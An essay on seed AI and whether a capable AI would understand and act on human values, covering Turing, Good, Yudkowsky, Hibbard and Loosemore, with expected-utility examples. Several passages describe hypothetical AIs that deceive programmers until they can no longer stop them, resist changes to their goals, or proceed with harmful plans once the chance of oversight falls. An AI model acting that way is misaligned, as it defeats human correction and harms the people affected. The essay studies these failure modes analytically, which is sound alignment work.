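# Seed AI and whether a capable AI would understand human values without alignment work

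## What a seed AI is and what "understanding human values" means

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence built to improve its own design repeatedly until it is far more capable than its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its risks, introduced the term in the late 1990s. Each version would design a more capable successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The expected end point is a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. No seed AI exists, although AI companies now use their systems to help build the next ones.

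A superintelligence could do great good or harm, so it matters what it would try to do. Some people expect a system that intelligent to work out for itself what humans want. Others reply that it might know what humans want and not care, or that its goals would already be in place before it knew. Much of the disagreement depends on what "understand" means.

### From the child machine to the seed AI

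The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had part of the idea. He proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that imitates an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. A human experimenter would still design each child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, using judgement to do faster what natural selection does by survival. Turing had trained one such machine with reward and punishment signals, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it.

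I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed giving that job to the machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who begin with the intelligence of a small lizard, work up to a baby and then to a baby Newton, and educate it. They would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good noted that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger. He guessed that this would all happen in 1978.

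Good made the idea famous in a paragraph published in 1965, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. According to a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), Good had already written in 1959 that the explosion might end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

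Yudkowsky (1999) defined a seed AI, in a mailing-list reply headed *Re: AI*, as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence for the next redesign, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new infrastructure with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length study of how to make such a system benevolent, shortened this to an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) kept that definition almost word for word and warned that self-improvement helps only once the AI has some intelligence to apply to it, so it can't replace the work of building a general intelligence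 in the first place.

Popular summaries define seed AI more loosely. The entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, describes a program that rewrites its source code without human intervention and probably starts with minimal intelligence. In the 2002 account, however, human programmers do nearly all of the improving in the early stages. This matters for the question of values because people who are still building a program can also teach and correct it.

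### How the scenario runs

A seed AI begins as a modest program that people write by hand. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a post about his own design, Yudkowsky (2001) listed the first milestones as getting the parts to work in isolation and then getting them to work together to produce a single "choreographed thought", with every step arranged beforehand by the programmers. The programmers also write the program's goals at this stage, when it has about as little knowledge as it ever will.

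At first, a seed AI can improve only small parts of itself, using simple measures of improvement that the programmers supply. Yudkowsky compared the earliest stage to an optimizing compiler, which makes code run faster without changing the algorithm. Later, the AI can invent and test new algorithms. Later still, it can connect a general idea of intelligence with its own source code well enough to add a new cognitive process that fits with the rest. Because the AI helped produce each component it has improved, it can try to improve that component again whenever its overall ability increases. Human culture lacks this loop because the brains that produce knowledge stay roughly constant as knowledge accumulates.

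Yudkowsky saw no reason for an AI's self-improvement to pause at the human level. He argued that humans are just the first species on Earth able to do computer science, and that it would be a strange coincidence if every route to further improvement closed exactly there. J. Storrs Hall pointed out in *Self-Improving AI* (2007) that arguments of this kind need a further step. If humans can build an artificial equal, that equal can presumably build another, but it does not follow that either of them can improve itself without limit.

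In 2013 Yudkowsky treated the speed of self-improvement as a question about returns on reinvested intelligence. He borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. With *k* below one, self-improvement dies out. For instance, an amount of work *w* might return only log(*w*), and reinvesting that gain would then return log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on for each further round. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment stops helping almost immediately. With *k* slightly above one, AI systems gradually speed up economic growth. With *k* well above one, a single system may pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky defended this last possibility, but conceded that nobody understands the space of cognitive algorithms well enough to make precise calculations.

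The AI's goals are supposed to stay the same through all of this. According to an earlier version of the seed AI entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, a program that can predict the effects of a modification will judge it by its current goals, and changing those goals would be bad by that standard. The entry concluded that a first version with a friendly goal and enough foresight would stay safe indefinitely. But by the same reasoning, a program with a mistaken goal would keep that goal too. Yudkowsky observed in 2001 that an AI whose highest goals are correct by definition has a motive to resist any attempt to change them, and he wanted the AI to be able to regard its own goals as possibly wrong or incomplete. He also doubted that any amount of programming or training would last through self-improvement if the starting system was stupid enough.

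### The assumptions of 2001

Forecasters and engineers mean different things by a conservative assumption. Yudkowsky took the example of a toll bridge. A cautious estimate of its revenue assumes half the expected traffic, whereas a cautious design assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. He then set out the two kinds of caution side by side for self-improving AI:

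| Matter | Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for a safety engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow; needs human help or real-world operations | Rapid and self-directed; no human input or real-world experience along the way |
| Starting point | Needs nearly human-level intelligence | Can begin without general intelligence |
| Takeoff | Months or years to pass the human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
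| What benevolence must survive | Minor changes in intelligence, outlook and architecture | Drastic changes in all of these |
| Balance of power | The AI has to cooperate with people, whatever its goals | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology and need not bargain |
| Mistakes | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must contain no error that people cannot recover from |

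Yudkowsky believed much of the right-hand column, although one can design for it without believing it. He called an extremely powerful AI, arriving through an ultrarapid takeoff, "actually the most likely scenario". His default was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and acquires nanotechnology as fast as physically possible. It would then have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. These views commit him to the fast takeoff and the lopsided balance of power, and leave little room for a second try. The row about the starting point is an exception, because in 2002 he recommended aiming for general intelligence first and allowed only that a program without it might in theory start the process.

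Yudkowsky also listed assumptions about hardware, transparency and the number of AIs. In this list, the cautious engineer expects buggy code, an AI that could hide its thoughts, many different AIs, and programmers who make fundamental philosophical errors. Yudkowsky himself thought programmer error "nearly certain", but he expected fairly ordinary hardware at first and only one AI. He listed "self-opaque neural nets" that lack the skill to rewrite their goals fully or to resist modification among the assumptions too hopeful to rely on. The AI systems that later came into wide use are neural networks and did not begin as programs that read and edit their own goal systems, so the hopeful assumption was closer to what happened on this point.

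### World models, goals and language models

A mind, in Yudkowsky's sense, has an image of how things are and an image of the outcome it seeks, and it chooses actions that it expects to lead from one to the other. A thermostat that starts the air conditioning at 74 degrees Fahrenheit and the heating at 72 steers a room towards 73, as he noted, but it has no image of the room. A system's world model is everything it represents about how things are and what would follow from its actions, including facts about people. Its final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, and anything else it pursues is a means.

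For an idealised agent the final goal takes the form of a utility function *U*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*.

The probabilities come from the world model and the utilities from the goal. Suppose a clever heating controller has U = −|T − 73|, where T is the temperature of a house at midnight. If the controller does nothing, the house cools to 60 degrees, which scores −13. If it runs the furnace, it expects 73 degrees with probability 0.9 and 65 degrees, because the furnace fails, with probability 0.1, so the expected score is −0.8. If it also leaves the electric oven on with the door open, the chance of a 65-degree house falls to 0.01 and the expected score rises to −0.08, so it leaves the oven on. The controller's world model may represent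 in detail how appalled the owner would be, but this affects the choice only if it affects the temperature, for example because the owner would get up and switch the oven off.

Real systems need not contain a utility function. Yudkowsky warned that a box marked "Goal B" in one of his diagrams might stand for a complex of memories and experiences. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots.

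A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text. Given a passage from an enormous collection, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Because people wrote most of the text, and much of it is about people, a network that predicts it well has learned a lot about them. Developers next train the model on examples of the conduct they want from it. They also use reinforcement learning, a later form of Turing's rewards and punishments, in which the model produces answers, human raters or other programs score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The developers choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write any goals that result. For the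 most part, they are in the position of the teacher Turing described, who can predict some of the pupil's behaviour without knowing quite what goes on inside.

### Three meanings of "understands human values"

After the 1999 post, a correspondent asked how anyone could make a program "understand" at all. In *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky referred him to a scheme of four stages: representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. *Creating Friendly AI* defines understanding a thing, in its glossary, as seeing what it does, what caused its features and how it fits into the larger world. This definition concerns what a system can do with its information and doesn't address consciousness. A label alone doesn't meet it. Yudkowsky remarked that a program with a token for "hamburger" knows nothing about hamburgers. Likewise, a variable named "human_values" would not give a program an understanding of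 human values.

"Understanding" human values can mean three different abilities, which an example from Yudkowsky helps to separate. In 2001 he imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, and each believes the side it favors is safer. Suppose a Dexter minister puts an AI in charge of traffic.

The AI may be able to **predict what people will say or approve**. It could forecast how both parties will vote and which report will please the minister, even if that report falsely credits driving on the right with fewer deaths. Flatterers have this ability too, and researchers can test for it directly by comparing the AI's forecasts with what people later say.

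It may also **grasp the intended meaning of an instruction**. The minister orders it to keep every car to the right. She means on the road, and she would want a car to swerve left if that were the only way to avoid hitting a child. She didn't say any of this, but she could confirm it if asked. Yudkowsky discussed a much larger failure of the same kind, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity. He pointed out that the story is shocking because everyone already knows that this is unfriendly behaviour. People make that judgement using mental processes they rarely notice.

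Finally, the AI may know **what people would want after ideal reflection**, meaning what both Dexters and Sinisters would choose if they knew the accident figures, reasoned well and put party loyalty aside. If driving on the left is safer, that choice conflicts with both what the minister would approve of and what she meant by her order. Yudkowsky had such cases in mind when he wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Traffic is an easy case, since the parties differ only over a fact. In other cases, we can't directly test whether the AI is right, because nobody has completed the reflection, and people who did might not all want the same things.

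### Alignment work and the question

Explicit alignment work is the deliberate effort to make a system's goals and conduct match what people want. People have to decide which values the system should have and produce a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, a problem called value identification or value specification. Making those values the system's own final goals is a separate problem, called value loading. The work also includes ensuring that good goals survive self-modification, keeping bad goals correctable, and testing whether any of this succeeded. In 2001, Yudkowsky divided the task differently, into content, acquisition and structure, which do not correspond one-to-one to these problems.

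Training that only makes a system more capable does not count as alignment work, even if the system learns a lot about people in the process. For language models, learning to predict text is capability training, but training on approved conduct is at least partly alignment work. A polite and helpful chatbot is therefore not an example of a system acquiring good values without alignment work.

In a 1982 passage that lukeprog quotes, Good wrote that philosophers had failed to settle the relevant problems in 2,500 years, and that one approach nobody could rule out was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then put the problems to it. That would work only if the machine knew the answers and had goals that led it to give them honestly and act on them. The question is whether a seed AI would come to understand human values simply by becoming more capable, and whether that understanding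 would come early enough, and influence its goals enough, to make explicit alignment work unnecessary.

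## The argument that a capable AI would know what people want

Some critics of the seed AI scenario think that its most famous accidents could not happen. A machine clever enough to cause them, they argue, would be clever enough to see that nobody wanted them. With "dangerous" meaning able to do catastrophic harm, the argument runs:

1. An AI can be dangerous only if its world model is very accurate.
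2. People and their wishes are part of the world.
3. So a dangerous AI knows the intended meaning of its instructions.
4. An AI that knows the intended meaning will act on it, or its makers can easily get it to.
5. So a dangerous AI would be safe, or its makers could easily make it safe.

The argument developed from replies by the researchers Bill Hibbard and Richard Loosemore to two imagined disasters. Neither stated it in this form, and Hibbard did not accept all of it.

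### The galaxy of smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) proposed building machines that love people. He preferred giving machines emotions to giving them fixed laws of conduct, such as those in Isaac Asimov's stories, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligence might look for loopholes in them. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate values, so that these machines would learn to repeat whatever made people happy. Hibbard acknowledged that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

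In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used this proposal as an example of technical failure, where code runs as written but does not do what its author expected. A recogniser trained on smiling people might respond the same way to a tiny picture of a smiley face. A superintelligence whose values were based on that recogniser could score far higher by covering the galaxy with molecular smiley faces than by making anyone happy.

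The chapter compared this to a story about the US Army. Yudkowsky tells the story at more length in *Magical Categories* and admits it may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

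Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser that reads faces better than any human and isn't fooled by tiny smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicted itself, because its AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

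Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a human smile from a molecular smiley. Even an ordinary neural network could, since the two images consist of different pixels. He denied only that the AI would classify them the way its makers intended. Suppose the trainers label three human smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. The rules "human smiles only" and "human smiles and molecular smileys" both fit every example, so the result depends on how the AI generalises.

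The number of rules that fit a set of labeled examples is usually enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into positive and negative. For images two pixels on a side, there are only 16 possible images and 2^16, or 65,536, ways of sorting them. If a trainer labels ten of the 16, each of the other six could still be positive or negative, which leaves 2^6, or 64, sortings that fit all the labels. A cleverer learner can't work out from the labels alone which of the 64 the trainer meant.

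A superintelligence would have more than the labels to learn from, however. Hibbard pointed out that people rely on shared categories to understand one another, and that almost everyone agrees a molecular smiley is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to match that consensus if its makers rewarded it for agreeing with people. This is a good reply to the claim that the AI could not find the right category, but choosing that reward and getting it to work is alignment work. Hibbard wanted engineers to design the machine's motives, and he never claimed that intelligence alone would lead to good ones.

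Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect recogniser would not solve the problem. An AI could value human smiles and count as a smile exactly what Hibbard would. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it behaves well. Once it is powerful, it can wire human faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. This AI has made no mistake about what a smile is, so Hibbard's charge of contradiction does not apply to it.

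By this time Hibbard had changed his proposal. In a 2004 version, the machine would keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement, and its idea of happiness would then train the rest of its behavior. The wired faces are a weaker objection to this version, since few people would agree that someone with a wired face was happy. Yudkowsky thought this version had the same fault, because the AI could mass-produce whatever it counted as agreement, such as tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard again answered that the AI's intelligence would let it classify things as people do. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger scenario, in which the machine has models of every human and of what makes each of them happy in the long term. Yudkowsky declined, saying that such refinements were beside the point.

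### The dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, extended Hibbard's charge to a family of scenarios. The title comes from a *New Yorker* article in which the psychologist Gary Marcus imagined that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore also quoted a version by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found. In that version, a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build them a utopia.

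Loosemore saw a "glaring inconsistency" in the idea that an AI could be intelligent enough that nobody can stop it, yet believe that benevolence might involve doing something violent to people against their will. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this as the best route to universal happiness.

This version of the charge applies to any AI, however it recognises faces, that goes ahead with a plan despite overwhelming evidence that the plan results from a programming error. In a longer version of the essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published, Loosemore added that an AI that ignores the evidence against the drip has probably ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development, so it is hard to see how it became superintelligent. He traced the scenarios to an assumption that an AI treats its own conclusions as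 beyond question, which he called the "doctrine of logical infallibility". He denied that his objection relied on attributing human traits to machines.

The argument from development works well for errors about facts, because an AI that ignores evidence that its bridges fall down will not become a great engineer. It works less well for a mistaken goal. The AI whose goal is to produce smiles makes accurate predictions and pleases its programmers throughout its early development, so they would see no sign of the mistake. Testing an AI's abilities may therefore weed out poor world models but leave a mistaken goal in place.

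Loosemore also suggested that programmers could add checking code, which compares what the AI is about to do with what they said they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replied that an AI that has to ask before acting would have to ask about the rewiring too. He argued that it would skip the question only if its designers had ranked efficiency above the check, which nothing forces them to do. His reply shows that the rewiring is not inevitable, but not that people know how to write a check that a much more intelligent system would interpret as they meant it.

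One commenter on Loosemore's essay thought he had made his task too easy. The commenter wrote that the drip and the smiley faces are only illustrations, the worry being that there are far too many ways to fail for anyone to list and block them all. That is a fair complaint about any reply to a single scenario, but Loosemore's charge is more general and depends on whether the premises hold for capable AI systems as a class.

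### Danger without understanding people

Hibbard stated premise 1 as "If it isn't intelligent, it isn't a threat." Taken literally, this is false, since a software fault in a radiotherapy machine can kill patients. The claim is much more plausible if the threat is an AI that acts on its own and does catastrophic harm while people try to stop it. Such an AI must have accurate knowledge of many things, but it is less clear whether it must know what people want.

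Defenders of alignment work reply that writing good software and working out what humanity wants are separate skills. Many people have the first skill, but nobody has fully mastered the second. A seed AI needs only to be good at programming AI systems to begin improving itself. It can do this without being good at moral psychology, and the same may be true of a system whose strength is engineering. Programming skill is also easier to train, because a program's speed can be measured, whereas people disagree about the right answer to an ethical dilemma.

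A good reply is that an AI that was harming people would have to understand them, because they would resist. They might cut its power, restore an earlier version or refuse to sell it equipment, and an AI with no idea of how they think would be easy to catch. To overcome their resistance, it would have to anticipate what they notice, whom they trust and when they become suspicious. An AI that had to deceive its makers for years would need a very good model of them.

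How much of this knowledge an AI needs depends on how much power it has. With its own nanotechnology, as in Yudkowsky's 2001 scenario, it could do enormous harm while knowing little about people, much as a builder can destroy an ants' nest without studying ants. If it had to work through human institutions for years, it would need to know far more. In a comment printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2012), which reprints material from the 2006 chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen complained that Yudkowsky jumps ahead to a superhuman AI without indicating how it got there. Allen expected the risks to depend on the route, for example whether it went through self-driving cars or military robots. Not knowing the route also makes premise 1 hard to assess.

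Getting past people also takes narrower knowledge than premise 3 requires. A burglar needs to know when a family goes on holiday and whether the neighbours watch the house, but not what would make the family's life go well. An AI doesn't need much social knowledge of its own if a human accomplice supplies it, as when someone uses an engineering system to design a weapon.

The argument also has a problem with timing, because Premise 1 describes an AI that is already dangerous. A seed AI may be too limited to harm anyone but already have a goal that will do harm once it has improved itself. Nothing in the argument implies that the AI understands people at that early stage. Its makers can still correct it then, but they have to notice the fault, and they have little reason to look for one in the AI whose goal is smiles.

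### Wishes as facts about the world

Premise 2 looks like a truism. If Anna wants tea, that is a fact about the world, and an AI can learn it. The same goes for what people will approve of and what they mean by an instruction.

It is more doubtful that a capable AI would know what people would want after ideal reflection. Yudkowsky used the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. He wrote that photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether ending her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition, so the considerations that bear on it would not have affected how anyone labelled the photographs.

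An AI that had read the court records and a library of moral philosophy could accurately report what each side believed and why. But if people would not all reach the same answer after reflection, there would be no shared answer for it to learn. Hibbard's appeal to consensus does not resolve these disagreements, because he claimed only that an AI would agree with people where people agree with each other.

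### Where "understanding" changes its meaning

Premises 1 and 2 support premise 3 only with an extra step, because an accurate world model need not contain everything in the world. A good map of a country's rivers, for example, may leave out its footpaths. Hibbard avoided this gap in 2001 by making social understanding the essential feature of a superintelligent machine, which would talk with billions of people and understand the thoughts of huge numbers of them at once. A superintelligence by that definition knows what people want, but a machine that didn't meet it might still be dangerous.

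The dopamine drip example suggests a better way to fill the gap. An AI that plans to put everyone on a drip has to anticipate resistance, or people will stop it. To predict that resistance in detail, it needs to know that people find the drip horrifying and that whoever asked for "pleasure" didn't mean this. Predicting what people will do is not quite the same as knowing what they meant. A nurse can predict that a toddler will fight a vaccination without concluding that the parents didn't ask for it. But the difference becomes small for a system that predicts people very well across many situations, including how they would explain an instruction if asked. If the AI can correctly predict how its programmers would answer "Did you mean this?", it has most of what premise 3 claims.

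The premises therefore call for different abilities:

| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Danger needs an accurate world model | The AI predicts what people will do, at least where they could get in its way |
| 2. Wishes are part of the world | There are facts about people's wishes for the AI to learn |
| 3. A dangerous AI knows what its instructions mean | The AI grasps their intended meaning |
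| 4. It will act on that meaning, or its makers can easily get it to | The AI grasps the intended meaning, and this knowledge guides what it does |
| 5. So it is safe, or easily made so | The AI acts on the intended meaning and, where the instruction is itself a mistake, on what people would want after reflection |

A superintelligence that can predict people can probably also grasp what they mean. The argument gives weaker support to the claim that it would be safe. An AI that does exactly what its instructions mean will still do harm if the person giving them is cruel or mistaken. In Yudkowsky's example, a traffic minister sincerely wants every car to drive on what is in fact the more dangerous side of the road. An AI that did what she meant would cause more deaths. An AI that protected people from such mistakes would need to know what they would want after reflection, and premises 1 to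 3 do little to show that it would know this.

The phrase "able to tell a smiley from a face" also shifts in meaning. It can mean that the AI detects a difference between two images, that it knows which of them its makers would count as happiness, or that its own values treat the two differently. A superintelligence with Hibbard's original hard-wired recogniser might tell them apart in the first two senses but not the third. Its world model would include the fact that people think molecular smileys are worthless, but the recogniser would still score them as smiles. Hibbard's contradiction arises only if the knowledge in the world model must also correct the recogniser.

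Yudkowsky denied that it must. He wrote that an AI does not receive its code as instructions it can review and reject, because "The AI *is* the code." He added that people who call the result stupid are judging it by the programmers' goal, which the AI may not have. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, describes Yudkowsky's position in similar terms. On this account, the AI hears people protest about the dopamine drip, updates its beliefs and puts them on it anyway.

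Most defenders of alignment work therefore accept premise 3 for a superintelligence. They expect it to know what people meant by their instructions, perhaps better than the people do. They reject premise 4 because they see no reason for this knowledge to change the AI's goals. They also doubt that the knowledge would come soon enough. In the 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky pointed out that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so its trainers never get the chance to mark one as a mistake. By the time it can make them, the trainers' frowns matter very little compared with a galaxy of smileys.

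## Why knowing what people want differs from wanting it

Premise 4 holds that an AI that knows the intended meaning of its instructions will act on it, or that its makers can easily get it to. Opponents answer with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". In stories, wishes usually go wrong because the genie is a fool or a cheat. The genie in the slogan understands the wish perfectly and bears no malice, but it isn't trying to do what the wisher meant.

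In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI whose final goal is to make people happy. It decides to do this by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom accepted that the AI may well know that its programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would use its knowledge of what they meant only as a means to that goal, for example by pretending to agree with them until they could no longer stop it.

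Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used evolution to illustrate how an AI could know what people want without wanting it. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children. People can understand this without coming to want as many children as possible, and can go on using contraception. The comparison is loose, since natural selection, unlike people, doesn't want anything.

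### A belief that changes nothing

Suppose an AI maximises expected utility, and its utility is the percentage of people whom its sensors score as happy. It is choosing between two plans. Putting everyone on a dopamine drip has a 0.9 probability of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0. Improving people's lives by ordinary means would score 60 for certain. The drip has an expected utility of 90, so the AI would choose it.

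EU(drip) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

EU(better lives) = 60

The AI chooses the drip. Now let *q* be the probability it gives to the programmers having meant something like the drip. To bring this belief into the sum, we split the drip's outcomes into those where they meant it and those where they didn't:

EU(drip) = *q* × 90 + (1 − *q*) × 90 = 90

The *q* cancels out, so the AI would still choose the drip even if it read all the programmers' emails and lowered *q* from 0.5 to 0.001.

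A different utility function would make the belief count. Suppose the AI loses 200 points for any plan that the programmers didn't mean:

EU(drip) = 90 − 200 × (1 − *q*)

When *q* is 0.001, the drip is worth −109.8. The AI is sure that the programmers would accept better lives, so the plan to give people better lives is still worth 60, and the AI chooses it over the drip whenever *q* is below 0.85. Its world model is the same as before, and only the utility function has changed.

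The programmers' wishes can also matter under the original function if the programmers can interfere. If they have a 50% chance of discovering the drip and stopping it, its value falls to 45, and the AI improves people's lives instead. From outside, this looks just like caring about what the programmers want. But if their chance of stopping the drip falls to 10%, the drip is worth 81 and the AI goes ahead with it.

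An AI is its code, and any part that reviews the rest also has to come from somewhere. Many people nonetheless feel that a very intelligent AI would notice a mistake in that code and correct it. In a passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky describes this as imagining a ghost in the machine that can overrule the code. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played far better than its programmers could. It did so because they wrote procedures for searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions, not just because the computer was fast. If they had accidentally scored the loss of a queen as a gain, a faster computer would have made the program better at losing its queen.

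The calculation refutes the claim that knowledge alone leads to action, because it describes an agent that has the knowledge and doesn't act on it. It doesn't show whether real AI systems will behave this way. It also doesn't refute the rest of premise 4, since the makers could apparently solve the problem by adding a 200-point penalty.

### Deciding well, learning, and wanting to learn

In 2001 Yudkowsky divided the work of building a friendly AI into three problems, which he called content, acquisition and structure. Content is building an AI that makes a given decision correctly, acquisition is building one that can learn to be friendly, and structure is building one that wants to learn this. An AI in charge of traffic has the right content if it lets a car swerve to the wrong side of the road to avoid a child. It can acquire that content if it is able to work out the exception from accident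 reports and conversations with the transport minister. It has the right structure if it treats the minister's corrections as a reason to drive cars differently rather than an obstacle to get around.

Yudkowsky thought that only structure is peculiar to friendly AI. Content and acquisition resemble the ordinary problems of getting an AI to use, learn and correct its skills and beliefs. He thought acquisition was probably the harder problem in absolute terms, but people have to solve it in general before they can build an AI intelligent enough to need friendliness. A more intelligent AI can also apply more intelligence to learning what is friendly, if it wants to.

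If a dangerous AI must be good at learning about people, the argument from danger to safety shows only that such an AI could acquire friendliness. Premise 4 depends on the assumption that the AI would also want to, or that this desire would be easy to add.

Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful that, with the right structure, programmers could in theory supply the content quite informally, by giving gut answers to the AI's questions about imaginary cases. But he warned that this could go wrong in several obvious ways unless the AI started with strong ideas about what to absorb and what to ignore.

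The 200-point penalty for plans that are "not what the programmers meant" hides the same difficulty, because somebody has to turn those words into something the AI can compute. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that it should be possible in principle to build an AI that understands what "do what we mean" involves and is motivated to do exactly that. People would not have to list and weight every human value, which the page describes as hopeless. But it calls the proposal alchemy when the AI is a huge network that people train without understanding what goes on inside it.

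An AI can care about people in many ways that they would hate. An AI that wants free people to get what they want might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might also count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous animals. An AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might make everyone live the same best day over and over.

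These cases illustrate the danger but don't show how likely it is, and the page says they are not predictions. A superintelligence that understood intended meaning would know that "free people" was not meant to include nematodes. The cases are worrying only if the AI's goal uses a different notion of "people" from the one in its world model. If its makers could connect the goal to the AI's own understanding of the phrase, most of these mistakes would disappear. Premise 4 assumes that this connection is easy to make, but the makers may have to set the goal before the AI can understand the phrase.

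### Can a fallible AI trust its goals?

Loosemore thinks that an intelligent AI would make the connection itself, because it would know that it can be wrong. Its abstract concepts may not refer clearly to anything, and its probabilities may contain errors. Limited computing power forces it to cut some lines of reasoning short, and its conclusion may depend on where it stopped. He imagines the programmers telling the dopamine-drip AI that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a design error which makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example. He writes that the scenario makes sense only if the AI replies "I don't care," which he considers a contradiction in an AI that knows it is fallible.

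In this conversation, however, the programmers treat errors in belief and errors in goals as the same thing. An AI that knows its beliefs can be wrong should check whether the drip would work. Suppose it checks and lowers its estimate of the probability that it would from 0.9 to 0.7. The drip is still worth 70, against 60 for better lives. If the estimate fell below 0.6, the AI would give up the drip, but only because it no longer expected the drip to raise the score.

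The programmers object that the goal they coded does not match their intentions. The AI already believes this, so it has no false belief to correct. It could doubt every step of its reasoning and still have no reason to prefer what they intended. It would doubt the goal only if it regarded the goal as an estimate of something else, such as what the programmers wanted.

Loosemore would reply that beliefs and goals are separate only in one kind of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores its knowledge as explicit statements, and a separate part holds goals and calculates expected utilities. He contrasts it with "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The goals are spread through the same network as everything else, so a lot of context affects every decision and no single faulty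 line can ruin the whole system. He knew of no logical design that worked at a human level, but he counted the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of swarm relaxation. He also predicted that a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm.

He is right that the drip calculation assumes a particular design. Neural networks, including language models, are closer to his swarm than to his logical machine, and a protest could influence such a system's behavior in many ways. But a swarm design doesn't guarantee that other people's wishes get much weight among its constraints. A confidence trickster, who is one of the seven billion, may understand his victims' wishes very well and use that knowledge to rob them. It is also unclear why a logical AI would rebuild itself. If it is about to use the drip, switching to a design that would make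 it improve people's lives instead would lower its expected score from 90 to 60, which by its current standard is a reason not to change.

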